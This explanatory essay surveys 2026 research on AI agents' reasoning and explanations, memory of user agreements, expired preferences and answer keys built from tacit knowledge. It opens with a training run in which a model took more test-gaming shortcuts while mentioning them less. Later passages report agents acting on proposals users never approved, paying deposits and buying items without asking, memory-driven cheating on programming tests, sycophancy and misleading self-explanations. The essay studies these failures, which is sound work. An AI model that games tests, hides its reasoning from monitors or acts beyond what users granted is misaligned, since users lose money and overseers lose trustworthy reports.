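Training a model to reason in ways its developers approve of is dangerous, as a small training run shows. Developers might be tempted to do this because a model's reasoning can reveal more than its answers. Google analyzed the run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, and looked at how often the model took shortcuts, meaning that it got a high score without properly doing the task. For example, a program might pass its tests by detecting that it is being tested.

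Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

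If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so training on the reasoning probably caused the change. This was a small run that did not produce any released model, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

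The change also made reasoning that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence of an honest solution. If we assume for simplicity that a model mentions a shortcut only when it takes one, such reasoning would favor an honest solution by 1 / 0.112, or about 9 to 1, at the start of training, but by only 1 / 0.364, or about 2.7 to 1, at the end.

A developer that trained an agent to give explanations users like could make its stated reasons less reliable in the same way. Mara would rather read that the agent cares about Harlow's cash flow than that it wants a discount. If enough users rewarded the nicer explanation, the agent might learn to give it while still paying to get the discount.

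### Whether explanations help predict behavior

People who favor explanations can reply that a useful explanation doesn't have to mention everything that influenced an action. It is useful to Mara if it helps her anticipate what the agent will do next. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an explanation of one decision helps somebody predict the decision in a similar case.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that judges whether two patients have heart disease and gives different answers, though the patients differ only in age. A faithful explanation of the first answer should mention age, which would give a reader a better chance of predicting the second.

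In February 2026, they tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven sets of data. The questions included whether an employee would leave a company, whether a cancer would return, and whom a car should hit in a moral dilemma. In most of the sets, the two cases in a pair came from real records and differed in at most two details. Five other models predicted what the tested model would answer in the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

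(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it misled the predictors.

Explanations from all 18 models raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This was 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement, so at best the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reading the models' reasoning instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion.

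Mayne and colleagues also compared models' own explanations with those written by other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that they contain some information about how the model itself decides, and don't help only because they are sensible arguments for the answer that any competent model could have written.

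But between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, which nobody could have predicted from its stated principle. Most misleading explanations did not involve sensitive traits such as sex. In income predictions, for example, explanations were more likely to mislead when a person's education changed than when their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues therefore think that most misleading explanations come from models' difficulty in describing how they weigh the relevant facts, rather than from attempts to hide a bias.

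Later evidence is less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) looked at unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended requests, which are closer to an agent's work than rows of patient data. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not help five other models predict how those two would behave. After the two were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently listed changes that they said would have altered their answers, but they were often wrong. The study covered only two models from one family, but the result suggests that explanations may be least useful when a user is trying to understand unusual behavior.

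The choice of predictor also matters. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict correctly without relying on the explanation. The predictor should therefore make one prediction before reading the explanation and another afterward, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). People may use an explanation differently from models, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both.

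### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Mara can apply the same method to her agent. She needs ten new supplier invoices and a friend who runs another shop. The friend sees how the agent handled Harlow's last invoice and writes down when he expects it to pay each new one. He reads the agent's explanation and makes a second set of predictions. A copy of the agent then processes the invoices without sending any money.

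Suppose he gets six right without the explanation and nine with it. The explanation's score is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 75%. But if the agent claims to pay small firms early and really pays for discounts, the explanation might lead him to get only four right, for a score of −50%. (These figures are invented, and ten invoices are too few for a precise score.)

Some of the invoices need to be ones the agent would pay on different dates depending on its reason. The invoices should also be similar enough to the original that the answer depends on the agent's explanation rather than on its other beliefs. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Asking the model whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill mainly tests its estimate of the bill's weight.

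If the predictions fail, Mara can narrow down the cause by adding the missing fact to the request. Suppose the agent says it pays two-person suppliers early but delays a payment to another one. She could run the invoice again with a line stating that the supplier has only two people. If the agent now pays early, it probably hadn't recalled the fact or hadn't looked for it. If it still waits until day thirty, it had the fact and didn't act on it, so its explanation was either false or a rule it can state but doesn't follow.

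An agent can score 100% and still be wrong about Mara. It might say that it pays Harlow early for the discount, and actually pay early for that reason. Mara can correct this mistake because she can trust the agent's explanation and see what is wrong with it. She is worse off with an agent that gives her own reason for paying Harlow but acts on a different one, because she would find nothing to correct in its explanation.

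## Whether more information about the user prevents wrong assumptions

Mara's agent had little information when it decided why she pays Harlow early. If it could also read her email, her calendar and her messages to the bookkeeper, it might find a note that Harlow can't afford to wait for its money. Companies that build memory for agents expect fuller records to replace such guesses with knowledge.

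A user's records can supply facts that an agent could not guess, such as a license plate number or the name of a hotel. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes standing in line at a tire shop without knowing the family minivan's tire size or plate number. Google's assistant Gemini, which had access to Woodward's email and photos, read the plate number from a photo and used an email to help identify the van's exact version. It also suggested all-weather tires because the photos showed road trips to Oklahoma. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes a request for restaurants near the user's hotel, which Gemini answers by looking up the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time and where the user has eaten before.

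Experiments also support the builders. In AdaptArena, the test of agents that use websites, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 7.7% of tasks when it had no information about the user and in 68.3% when it had a complete written profile. The information had to be about the right person. When Shin and colleagues replaced the user's recorded history with that of someone with conflicting preferences, Gemini's success rate fell from 15.6% to 7.5%, about the same as with no history.

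But Woodward also mentions a case where more records don't help. Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user actually goes there out of love for a son. A devoted parent could have as many of these photos as a keen golfer. If each photo is equally likely under both explanations, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the combined ratio for 300 photos is 1^300, which is still 1. The photos should therefore leave the probability of each explanation unchanged.

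Mara's payments to Harlow are like those photos, but one email to her bookkeeper might settle why she pays early. Extra records help only if they include something more likely under one explanation than the other.

Fuller records also contain more of what the agent itself has said, and an agent can mistake its own suggestions for the user's wishes.

### What the user and the agent have settled

*Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) explain that saying something isn't enough to add it to the common ground. One person presents it, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The process is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

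People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that fits. Clark and Brennan argue that if people only watched for signs of trouble, they would often assume, with little justification, that they had been understood. In one of their examples, from the Marx Brothers, Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico heard every word but didn't realize that Groucho was introducing Mr. Jones.

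An agent needs more than this kind of acceptance, because a user can understand a proposal without agreeing to it. Suppose Mara's agent tells her that from now on it will pay suppliers in time to get their discounts, and she replies by asking whether the envelopes have arrived. She may have understood the proposal, but she hasn't agreed to it. For an agent, common ground therefore has to mean what both sides have accepted as settled, not what one side has only proposed.

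*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) tested in October 2026 whether agents can distinguish knowing a user from knowing what they have established with that user.

### Five versions of the same history

The test has 160 scenarios, spread over ten invented users. In each one, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. For example, a user mentions an invitation to an open house, and the assistant replies that it will accept, and that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Each scenario comes in five versions:

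| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The user tells the assistant to make that the default. |
| Ignored | The user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. |
| Limited | The user agrees, but only for friends from painting class. |
| Revised | The user agrees, then later tells the assistant to ask before replying. |
| Never proposed | The assistant doesn't suggest a standing arrangement. |

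Later, the user mentions that a coworker has invited them to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant has permission to accept without asking only in the first version.

The five versions of each of the 160 scenarios make 800 test instances, which Chen and colleagues placed in histories of 18 conversations covering two to five months. Within a scenario, the later request is always the same, and the histories differ only in what was proposed and how the user responded. *Unconfounding Common Ground* sets out the same principle for human conversation, where experiments should keep the information constant and vary only whether it is shared.

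Chen and colleagues score the agents on matched pairs, in two ways:

- *Sensitivity* pairs the accepted version with the ignored one. The agent has to act in the first and ask in the second.
- *Contextual selectivity* uses the limited version with two different requests. The agent has to act on an invitation from a painting-class friend and ask about one from a coworker.

Each score is the share of pairs in which both actions are right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. An agent that ignores what the user said and acts with probability *a* has an expected score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 0.25, when *a* = 0.5.

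### Good memory and poor judgment

Chen and colleagues tested four memory systems with four small models: GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash. They also ran the models with no memory and with the full text of every past conversation. Qwen and DeepSeek had the highest scores:

| Memory | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, DeepSeek | Selectivity, Qwen | Selectivity, DeepSeek |
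|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Full history | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Mem0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| A-Mem | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| MemOS | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| LangMem | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

No combination of model and memory scored above 0.23 on sensitivity, so none did better than a coin toss. Qwen with LangMem scored 0.75 on an established test of tracking a user's changing preferences. Pair scoring is stricter, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a memory system can evidently track what users like and still fail to record what they agreed to.

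The agents did little better when they could read everything. In one scenario, the assistant says it will send market reports to clients as soon as they are drafted, without waiting for approval. The user replies with a question about the next Warriors home game, and later mentions that a report for a client is ready. Given the whole conversation, all four models sent the report without asking.

Some extra information made the agents worse. Qwen with Mem0 acted on 26% of the proposals that users had ignored, and on 53% after Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to its memory. The rate rose in all eight combinations of model and memory system for which they report this comparison. In one case, the assistant had offered to book campsites automatically, and the user had ignored the offer. Three models using MemOS asked before paying a $95 nonrefundable deposit, but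 once the old offer was in their memory, all three made the booking.

Telling the agents whether the user had accepted each proposal helped much more. Qwen's sensitivity rose from 0.09 with only the text of the proposals to 0.34 when the user's response was added as a label. DeepSeek's rose from 0.07 to 0.41, while Gemini's stayed near zero.

The full history already contained the user's replies, so the label mainly made a known fact explicit, but the difference was still large. In a separate run, letting DeepSeek reason before acting raised its sensitivity from 0.06 to 0.16 with the full history and from 0.43 to 0.73 with the labels. The gain was larger with the labels, when the agent didn't first have to work out what the user had agreed to.

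### Where the user's answer gets lost

Chen and colleagues checked whether the memory system had lost the user's response when writing its notes or when retrieving them, or whether the agent had the response and acted wrongly anyway. These are the shares of errors, in percent:

| Memory | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Available, but the agent acted wrongly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0 | 0 | 71 | 29 |
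| Mem0 | 28 | 35 | 20 | 17 |
| A-Mem | 5 | 55 | 20 | 20 |
| MemOS | 12 | 24 | 47 | 17 |
| LangMem | 46 | 0 | 31 | 23 |

LangMem lost the most when writing memories. In one scenario, the assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changes the subject to a passport. LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". All four models later bought an author-narrated audiobook without asking, and Qwen explained that it was following the user's preference.

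A-Mem usually stored the conversation but failed to retrieve it. The user's response could be recovered from the stored notes in 94% of the matched pairs, but from the retrieved notes in none of them. A-Mem searches for notes that resemble the request, as in the InMind tests, and a short reply such as "Perfect" has almost nothing in common with a request.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each using its own memory system. When these agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. If Mara's agent did this, weeks later it would treat its own remark about discounts as something she wanted. She might then read it in the memory file and assume she had said so.

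With Qwen, turning on memory in Hermes cut needless requests for confirmation by 24 percentage points and raised sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.21. But it also made the agent act on ignored proposals 14 percentage points more often.

### Keeping a record of agreements

Chen and colleagues built a remedy called Grounding Layer that works alongside an agent's existing memory. After each conversation, a model updates a list of arrangements, noting who proposed each one, whether the user accepted it, what limits the user set and which words show this. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message or making a purchase, a check compares the action with the list. A second check searches the original conversations for anything the list missed.

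Grounding Layer raised sensitivity in all ten combinations tested, to between 0.36 and 0.56. DeepSeek with the full history improved most, from 0.06 to 0.56. Among cases where Qwen with LangMem should have asked for permission, the share in which it acted without permission fell from 44% to 8%. But even the best combination got nearly half of the pairs wrong.

The list may not be the main reason for the improvement. For Qwen with MemOS, checking actions against the existing memory raised sensitivity from 0.13 to 0.29, and letting the check read the original conversations raised it to 0.36. Adding the list raised it to 0.41, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. DeepSeek gained more from the list, going from 0.27 to 0.44.

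Real users also rarely give a clear yes or no. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals that ChatGPT made in real conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of the proposals, went along with 41% without explicitly accepting them, and ignored 24%. For example, a user whose assistant offers to register them for in-person classes might reply, "Email me the schedule and the address." That seems to accept this registration, but it would be a stretch to treat it as permission to register them for every future class.

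These experiments used only small models, and larger ones may be better at detecting when a user has ignored a proposal. Results from larger models on related problems are mixed.

### True preferences in the wrong place

An agent can also go wrong with preferences that the user really has. In AdaptArena, each user had twelve, and most tasks depended on only one or two. The agents did best when Shin and colleagues told them only what mattered for the task:

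| Model | Success with the whole profile | Success with only the relevant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 25.2% | 40.8% |

The whole profile includes everything in the last column, so the additional true information lowered each model's score by 15 to 21 percentage points. In one task, an agent looking for blue cheese correctly remembered that the user liked European cheese, but it also sorted the products the way the user usually did, which changed the order of the list and led to the wrong answer. In another, an agent looking for a USB mouse overlooked the user's preference for gaming products and applied a general rule about filtering instead.

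Knowing when to ignore a preference is a skill of its own, and Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested it in January 2026. In their example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. An assistant that uses the preference will recommend fast tracks. For each combination of a request and a preference, the model had to decide whether the preference should be ignored, play a part or determine the answer. These are the results for two of the three kinds:

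| | Correct when the preference should be ignored | Correct when it should determine the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 24% |

The models did this badly even though their instructions were to judge whether each preference applied. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people dismissed all of them 75% of the time, while GPT-5 never did.

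Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The three larger models fit this pattern, but the smallest did worst, and four models are too few to establish a trend. All four are also old now.

One remedy has the model predict how the user would have worded the request if the preference had mattered. For example, someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it. With this remedy, the assistant handled every preference correctly in 24% of requests, compared with 6.7% for the best alternative.

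According to MediaPost, Google calls this problem "tunnel vision". Better search is unlikely to solve it, because a preference for rhythmic music *is* related to a request for music. *OP-Bench* (2026) similarly finds that a stored memory may be closely related to a request and still be wrong to use.

Memory can cause problems beyond awkward recommendations. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents gave in to the user's existing opinions in 19.3% of tests without memory and in roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents wrote their own notes during ordinary work, and a procedure for repairing tests learned in earlier sessions led them to cheat on later programming tasks. Mara's agent could make a milder version of this mistake. If it had learned to pay Harlow early and concluded that Mara likes to pay promptly, it might start paying the large mill early too.

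### Preferences that have expired

Some preferences apply only for a time. A person planning a cruise may want to hear about ports for a month and never again. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested larger models on this in August 2026. They built 200 simulated users from over a million anonymized records of what people did on social media, and gave them histories across six apps. One set of questions came after a short-term interest had ended. These are the shares of answers that still relied on it:

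| How the agent used the history | Answers relying on an expired preference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with a summary it had written | 25.7% |
| Coding agents searching the stored files (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 37% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5 with notes retrieved by Mem0 | 51.4% |

Mem0 did worst because it retrieves notes by topic, so an old note about cruises still matches a question about cruises. GPT-5.5 also scored higher overall on these questions with its summary (about 80%) than with the complete history (73%), which was around 90 times as long.

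*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) likewise finds that a memory kept in files captures changes in a user's preferences better than systems that retrieve separate notes, but it did not prevent preferences from being applied in the wrong situations. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) suggests marking old notes as active, replaced, contradicted or only historical. Dates alone would not be enough, because Mara's oldest habit may still be current while last month's instruction was for a single order.

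### Which wrong assumptions more information removes

Complete records are best for details that somebody once wrote down. When Jiang and colleagues' simulated users vaguely recalled an old post and asked for help finding it, GPT-5.5 succeeded 48.8% of the time with the full history and 6.2% with the summary. Complete records also help when a user has explicitly changed an arrangement. In the revised version of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, agents acted correctly 73.6% of the time with the full history, compared with 39.5% to 59.1% with the four memory systems.

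When a model can learn a detail only by asking the user, more history may make it less likely to indicate that the detail is missing. Jiang and colleagues included tasks that required a personal fact the user had never shared, and the effect of more history depended on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 72.2% on these tasks with a summary and 47.0% with the full history, while GPT-5.5 scored 83.3% with a summary and 89.0% with the full history.

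The wrong assumptions that fuller records create are harder for Mara to spot than a default guess, because each has some basis in what happened. Her agent once proposed paying in time for discounts, and she asked it to pay the ink company early in a month when she needed a rush order. An accurate note of either could still lead the agent next year to pay the wrong supplier early, unless the note also recorded who made the suggestion, whether she agreed and how long the arrangement was meant to last.

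Before giving the agent her whole mailbox, Mara could test two copies of it that can't send money, one with the mailbox and one without, on the same invoices. These should include a Harlow bill without the discount, which the mailbox might help with, and several ordinary bills that the agent already handles correctly. If the copy with the mailbox gets those ordinary bills wrong, the extra records are leading it to make new assumptions.

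## Who can say what the right answer was

Mara can't say that either copy got a bill wrong unless she knows when the copy should have paid it. A test scores an agent against an *answer key*, a record of what the user would have wanted. Mara can write the entry for Harlow without thinking. An entry for a customer who is six weeks late paying her would be much harder to write, because she decides how firm a reminder should be by changing the draft until it sounds right.

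Most tests of agents get around this problem by inventing the knowledge. Tian and colleagues wrote the private conventions that their agent had to follow, and tests with simulated users give each simulated user a list of preferences. The answer key is certain, but only because somebody stated the knowledge to write the test. Knowledge that a person has never stated, and perhaps can't state, needs a different kind of answer key.

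### The case against any written key

Harry Collins, who divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, gives the strongest reason to doubt that an answer key is possible for the collective kind. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he argues that knowledge belongs to groups, and that a brain mostly draws it from the groups around it. Members of such a group share knowledge that an outsider would have to learn, which is why pretending to be a plumber when questioned by plumbers is much harder than pretending to wear shoelaces, which takes only a lie.

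If the knowledge belongs to a group, the right answer is whatever the group's members would accept now, and that can change without anyone announcing it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to suit the occasion. A greeting in the wrong setting can seem hostile or mad. Mara's reminders are like greetings, because words that her oldest customer takes as a friendly nudge might offend a new one. A list of approved wordings would therefore be wrong for some customers from the start and would go out of date for the rest.

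Collins thinks language models come closer to joining a group than earlier AI did. Older programs followed rules that engineers had extracted from experts, while language models absorb the language of a changing society. But they absorb it from text, and Collins and Thorne argue that people pass on new knowledge mainly through speech.

Collins and Thorne's main example comes from physics. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The paper looked professional and its author was a physics professor, but the physicists recognized it as fringe science and didn't pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the citations seemed to circulate among a few like-minded people. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgments by talking in small, closed groups that don't include language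 models. They accept that a model might reach the same judgment from patterns in the written record, but a rule built on those patterns would also reject every radical new idea.

Another of their examples shows that even experts may not know why a practice works. People who built an early type of laser from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which reduced its inductance, the property that slows sudden changes in current. A builder could follow the practice without knowing any of this. An examiner could therefore have judged whether the capacitor was in the right place years before anyone could have judged an explanation of why it belonged there.

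### A puzzle after the apocalypse

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also tested 20 recent models on a version of the Monty Hall problem set "after the apocalypse". A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to show a goat and offers a switch, which would raise the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. All 20 models said the contestant should switch, but all ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

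The comparison has weaknesses. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, who could then see that the apocalypse was the new part, while the models got only the new version. They also left out four of the 14 human replies, two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original solution. Two of the remaining ten people wrongly thought that the odds were now even, so besides the reason about goats, they had a faulty reason for not switching.

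The bigger problem is that the answer key depends on what the contestant wants, which the question doesn't specify. Collins and Thorne assume that a survivor would prefer a goat, and the people they asked shared that assumption. It may well be collective knowledge, but somebody who answered "switch, if you want the car" would not have been wrong.

These models are long out of date. Collins and Thorne expected later models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people had written about it, and would not take that as a sign of better reasoning. Only success on a puzzle nobody has discussed could count against their view. This is fair, because any test of an agent needs new cases. Collins and Thorne also concede that a model able to follow speech might one day learn from an expert community, but it would still lack the general training that members have before they join.

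Collins, Thorne and colleagues (2026), in *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge*, trace 13 kinds of failure to one main cause, where models get their information. Other researchers use "tacit knowledge" in a sense that narrows the dispute. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, who looked at which other beliefs change when a speaker revises one. Davies asks how knowledge is organized inside one speaker, while Collins asks whether the speaker belongs to a community. An agent could therefore have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense and still not know what Mara's customers would find rude.

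Collins's argument is strongest for matters such as the tone of a reminder. It has little force for Harlow, because Mara could state the right answer in one sentence. In many cases between these two, a person can explain part of how she decides but leaves out the rest.

### What experts leave out of their explanations

A tester might try to write the answer key by interviewing the expert. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (October 2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues compared guidance from interviews with guidance that a model drew from what experts did. They registered their plans in advance.

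They used an existing set of 700 real conversations in which a math tutor helps a child in first to fifth grade. Each ends with the child making a mistake. The set includes what the original novice tutor replied and what an expert teacher would have replied. The researchers who collected it had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

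Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own guidance by extracting "the thinking process of expert math teachers", with or without access to 320 of the conversations. They then tested the guidance in two ways. GPT-4o used it to answer children's mistakes in 122 new conversations, and 456 people with no experience of tutoring math each answered five. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was, and scored its own replies for sounding human as well. These are the results in points:

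| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without the conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written from the conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written from the conversations, in any format | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Novices did best with guidance that the model had written from the conversations in a format it chose. They came 0.52 points closer to the experts than novices who had the interview guidance, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They scored slightly above the experts, but the margin of error runs from about 0.8 points above the experts to 0.6 below.

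This advantage appeared only when the model had both the conversations and a free format. When it had to fit what it had learned into three steps, as in the interview guidance, novices did no better than with that guidance. A free format without the conversations did not help either. So part of the problem with the interview guidance may be its form. It gives about ten strategies and intentions to choose from, which is useful for analyzing a lesson but hard for a beginner to act on.

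The second of the eight steps in the successful guidance told the tutor to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of novices' replies then opened with something like "Good try". The experts had mentioned encouragement too, but only as one option among several. Nearly all of the reliable advantage over the interview guidance was in how caring the replies were, where novices came 0.82 points closer to the experts. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance.

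### Had the model only copied a style?

Cho and colleagues tested whether the model had only picked up the experts' style by giving it between one and 320 conversations. With one to three, its guidance led to replies that scored around or below the experts' level. With more, the scores rose and then leveled off. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was learning how experts decide. But a model might also need several examples to pick up a style, so this result doesn't distinguish the two very well.

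In a more informative check, they replaced the guidance with tips from other sources and had GPT-4o write new replies. Replies based on the guidance from the conversations scored 0.59 and 0.26 points higher than replies based on two sets of tips for writing tutors, and still scored 0.39 and 0.21 points higher after the writing terms in those tips were swapped for math terms. But two sets of general advice about correcting students, taken from university web pages, did about as well overall as the guidance from the conversations. Replies based on the general advice were less useful, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but at least as caring.

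General advice is equivalent to a default guess, and it matched the model's guidance on caring, the measure where that guidance had clearly beaten the interviews. The advantage over the interviews is therefore weak evidence that the model had uncovered something the experts couldn't put into words. The model's guidance was more useful than general advice, which is better evidence that the model had learned something specific to teaching math.

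GPT-4o wrote the guidance, used it and scored the results, which raises a further doubt about the scores. Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to score 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. The tutors and GPT-4o ranked the replies similarly overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more about caring (0.79) than about usefulness (0.54). Using Grok as the scorer gave much the same results, and so did repeating the first experiment with two Claude models from 2025. An older and weaker Claude model could not produce guidance that helped.

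Still, GPT-4o scored the experts' own replies only about 0.04 points higher than its own replies without guidance. Either these teachers had little to add in a short written reply, or the scores didn't capture what made them experts. Nobody measured whether the children learned more, which would have helped settle which explanation was right.

Mara's answer key therefore shouldn't come only from an interview. If somebody asked how she writes to late customers, she might say that she is polite but firm, and forget to mention that she always asks after the customer's family first. Her sent mail would show this habit but not the reason for it, so somebody would still need to ask her why she does it.

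### How much a list of criteria misses

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how much of people's judgment a good list of criteria leaves out. It uses 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments that people made of them in ordinary life, such as accepting a research paper, buying a short story or voting for a joke. The judgments make up 42 tasks in seven fields. The total is a poor guide to how much data each task has, because about 219 million of the judgments are reactions to news posts on Twitter and 76 million are votes on jokes, while one task covers only 72 comedy sketches.

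For each task they built three predictors of what people would prefer:

- The first uses only *programs*, such as one that checks whether a change to some software breaks any tests.
- The second adds *written criteria*, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applies to each text.
- The third is a *trained model* that sees the texts, the people's choices and the scores on the criteria.

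If the trained model predicts better than the written criteria, it has picked up something the criteria don't express. Spangher and colleagues call the difference an articulability gap. They score each predictor by how often it ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

(criteria − 0.5) / (trained model − 0.5)

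For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. After subtracting 0.5 from each score, the criteria's result is about 57% of the model's (0.165 / 0.292).

The criteria captured at least 85% of what could be predicted in coding, math, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. They missed more on some individual tasks, up to 28% in coding and 26% in math. For research papers, they captured 64% of what could be predicted about prizes and 58% about citations. They also tended to miss more when more people took part in a judgment, as one would expect if some of the knowledge belongs to groups.

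When the trained model and the criteria disagreed about which of several papers others would cite most, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria.

Spangher and colleagues tried to explain the gaps away. They used four methods to search for criteria, estimated what further searching would add, improved the wording of the criteria, and tried stronger models as judges. They also removed features that predict votes but are unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a story was posted. The gaps remained, although the size of some depends on these corrections. Removing the features unrelated to quality lowered the trained model's score on the Reddit stories toward 0.73. At 0.73, the criteria would capture about 72% of the preference rather than 57%.

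Even so, they don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They have ruled out some other explanations, but they haven't shown that what remains is tacit knowledge as Polanyi or Collins meant it. Two people who read texts with large gaps could often name what the texts had in common, such as a twist at the end or a new idea. People can evidently put some of the gap into words, but a language model can't reliably judge a text by those words.

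Their method also measures only preferences that many people share, and it treats one person's taste as noise. If Mara likes her reminders blunter than most owners do, the gap does not include that preference. She could not train her own model this way either, because the method needs thousands of such decisions and she has made perhaps a few hundred.

### Asking those who would know

A tester without a written standard can ask people who hold the knowledge to judge the results. The developers of MYCIN did this in a 1979 study that Clancey worked on. For each of ten patients with meningitis, they collected treatment recommendations from MYCIN, five members of Stanford's medical faculty and less experienced doctors. Eight specialists from elsewhere judged the treatments without knowing which came from the program. They found MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time and each faculty member's acceptable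 between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time.

The specialists did not have to explain what makes a treatment good, and because they didn't know who had recommended it, they couldn't favor their colleagues over a machine. The scores also show why a written key would have failed. Even the best source satisfied them only about two-thirds of the time, so a key by any one specialist would have marked many treatments wrong that another would have prescribed. (MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member came to just two ratings out of 80, which is too few to rank them.)

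Mara can run a similar test with reminders to late customers. She would mix her agent's drafts with drafts from a copy that has had no access to her records and some she wrote herself last year, with names and dates changed. A friend would shuffle them, and she would mark whether she would send each one. If she accepts the copy's drafts as often as her agent's, the test has shown no sign that the agent learned her manner. The share of her own drafts she accepts shows how high a score she can reasonably expect from the agent.

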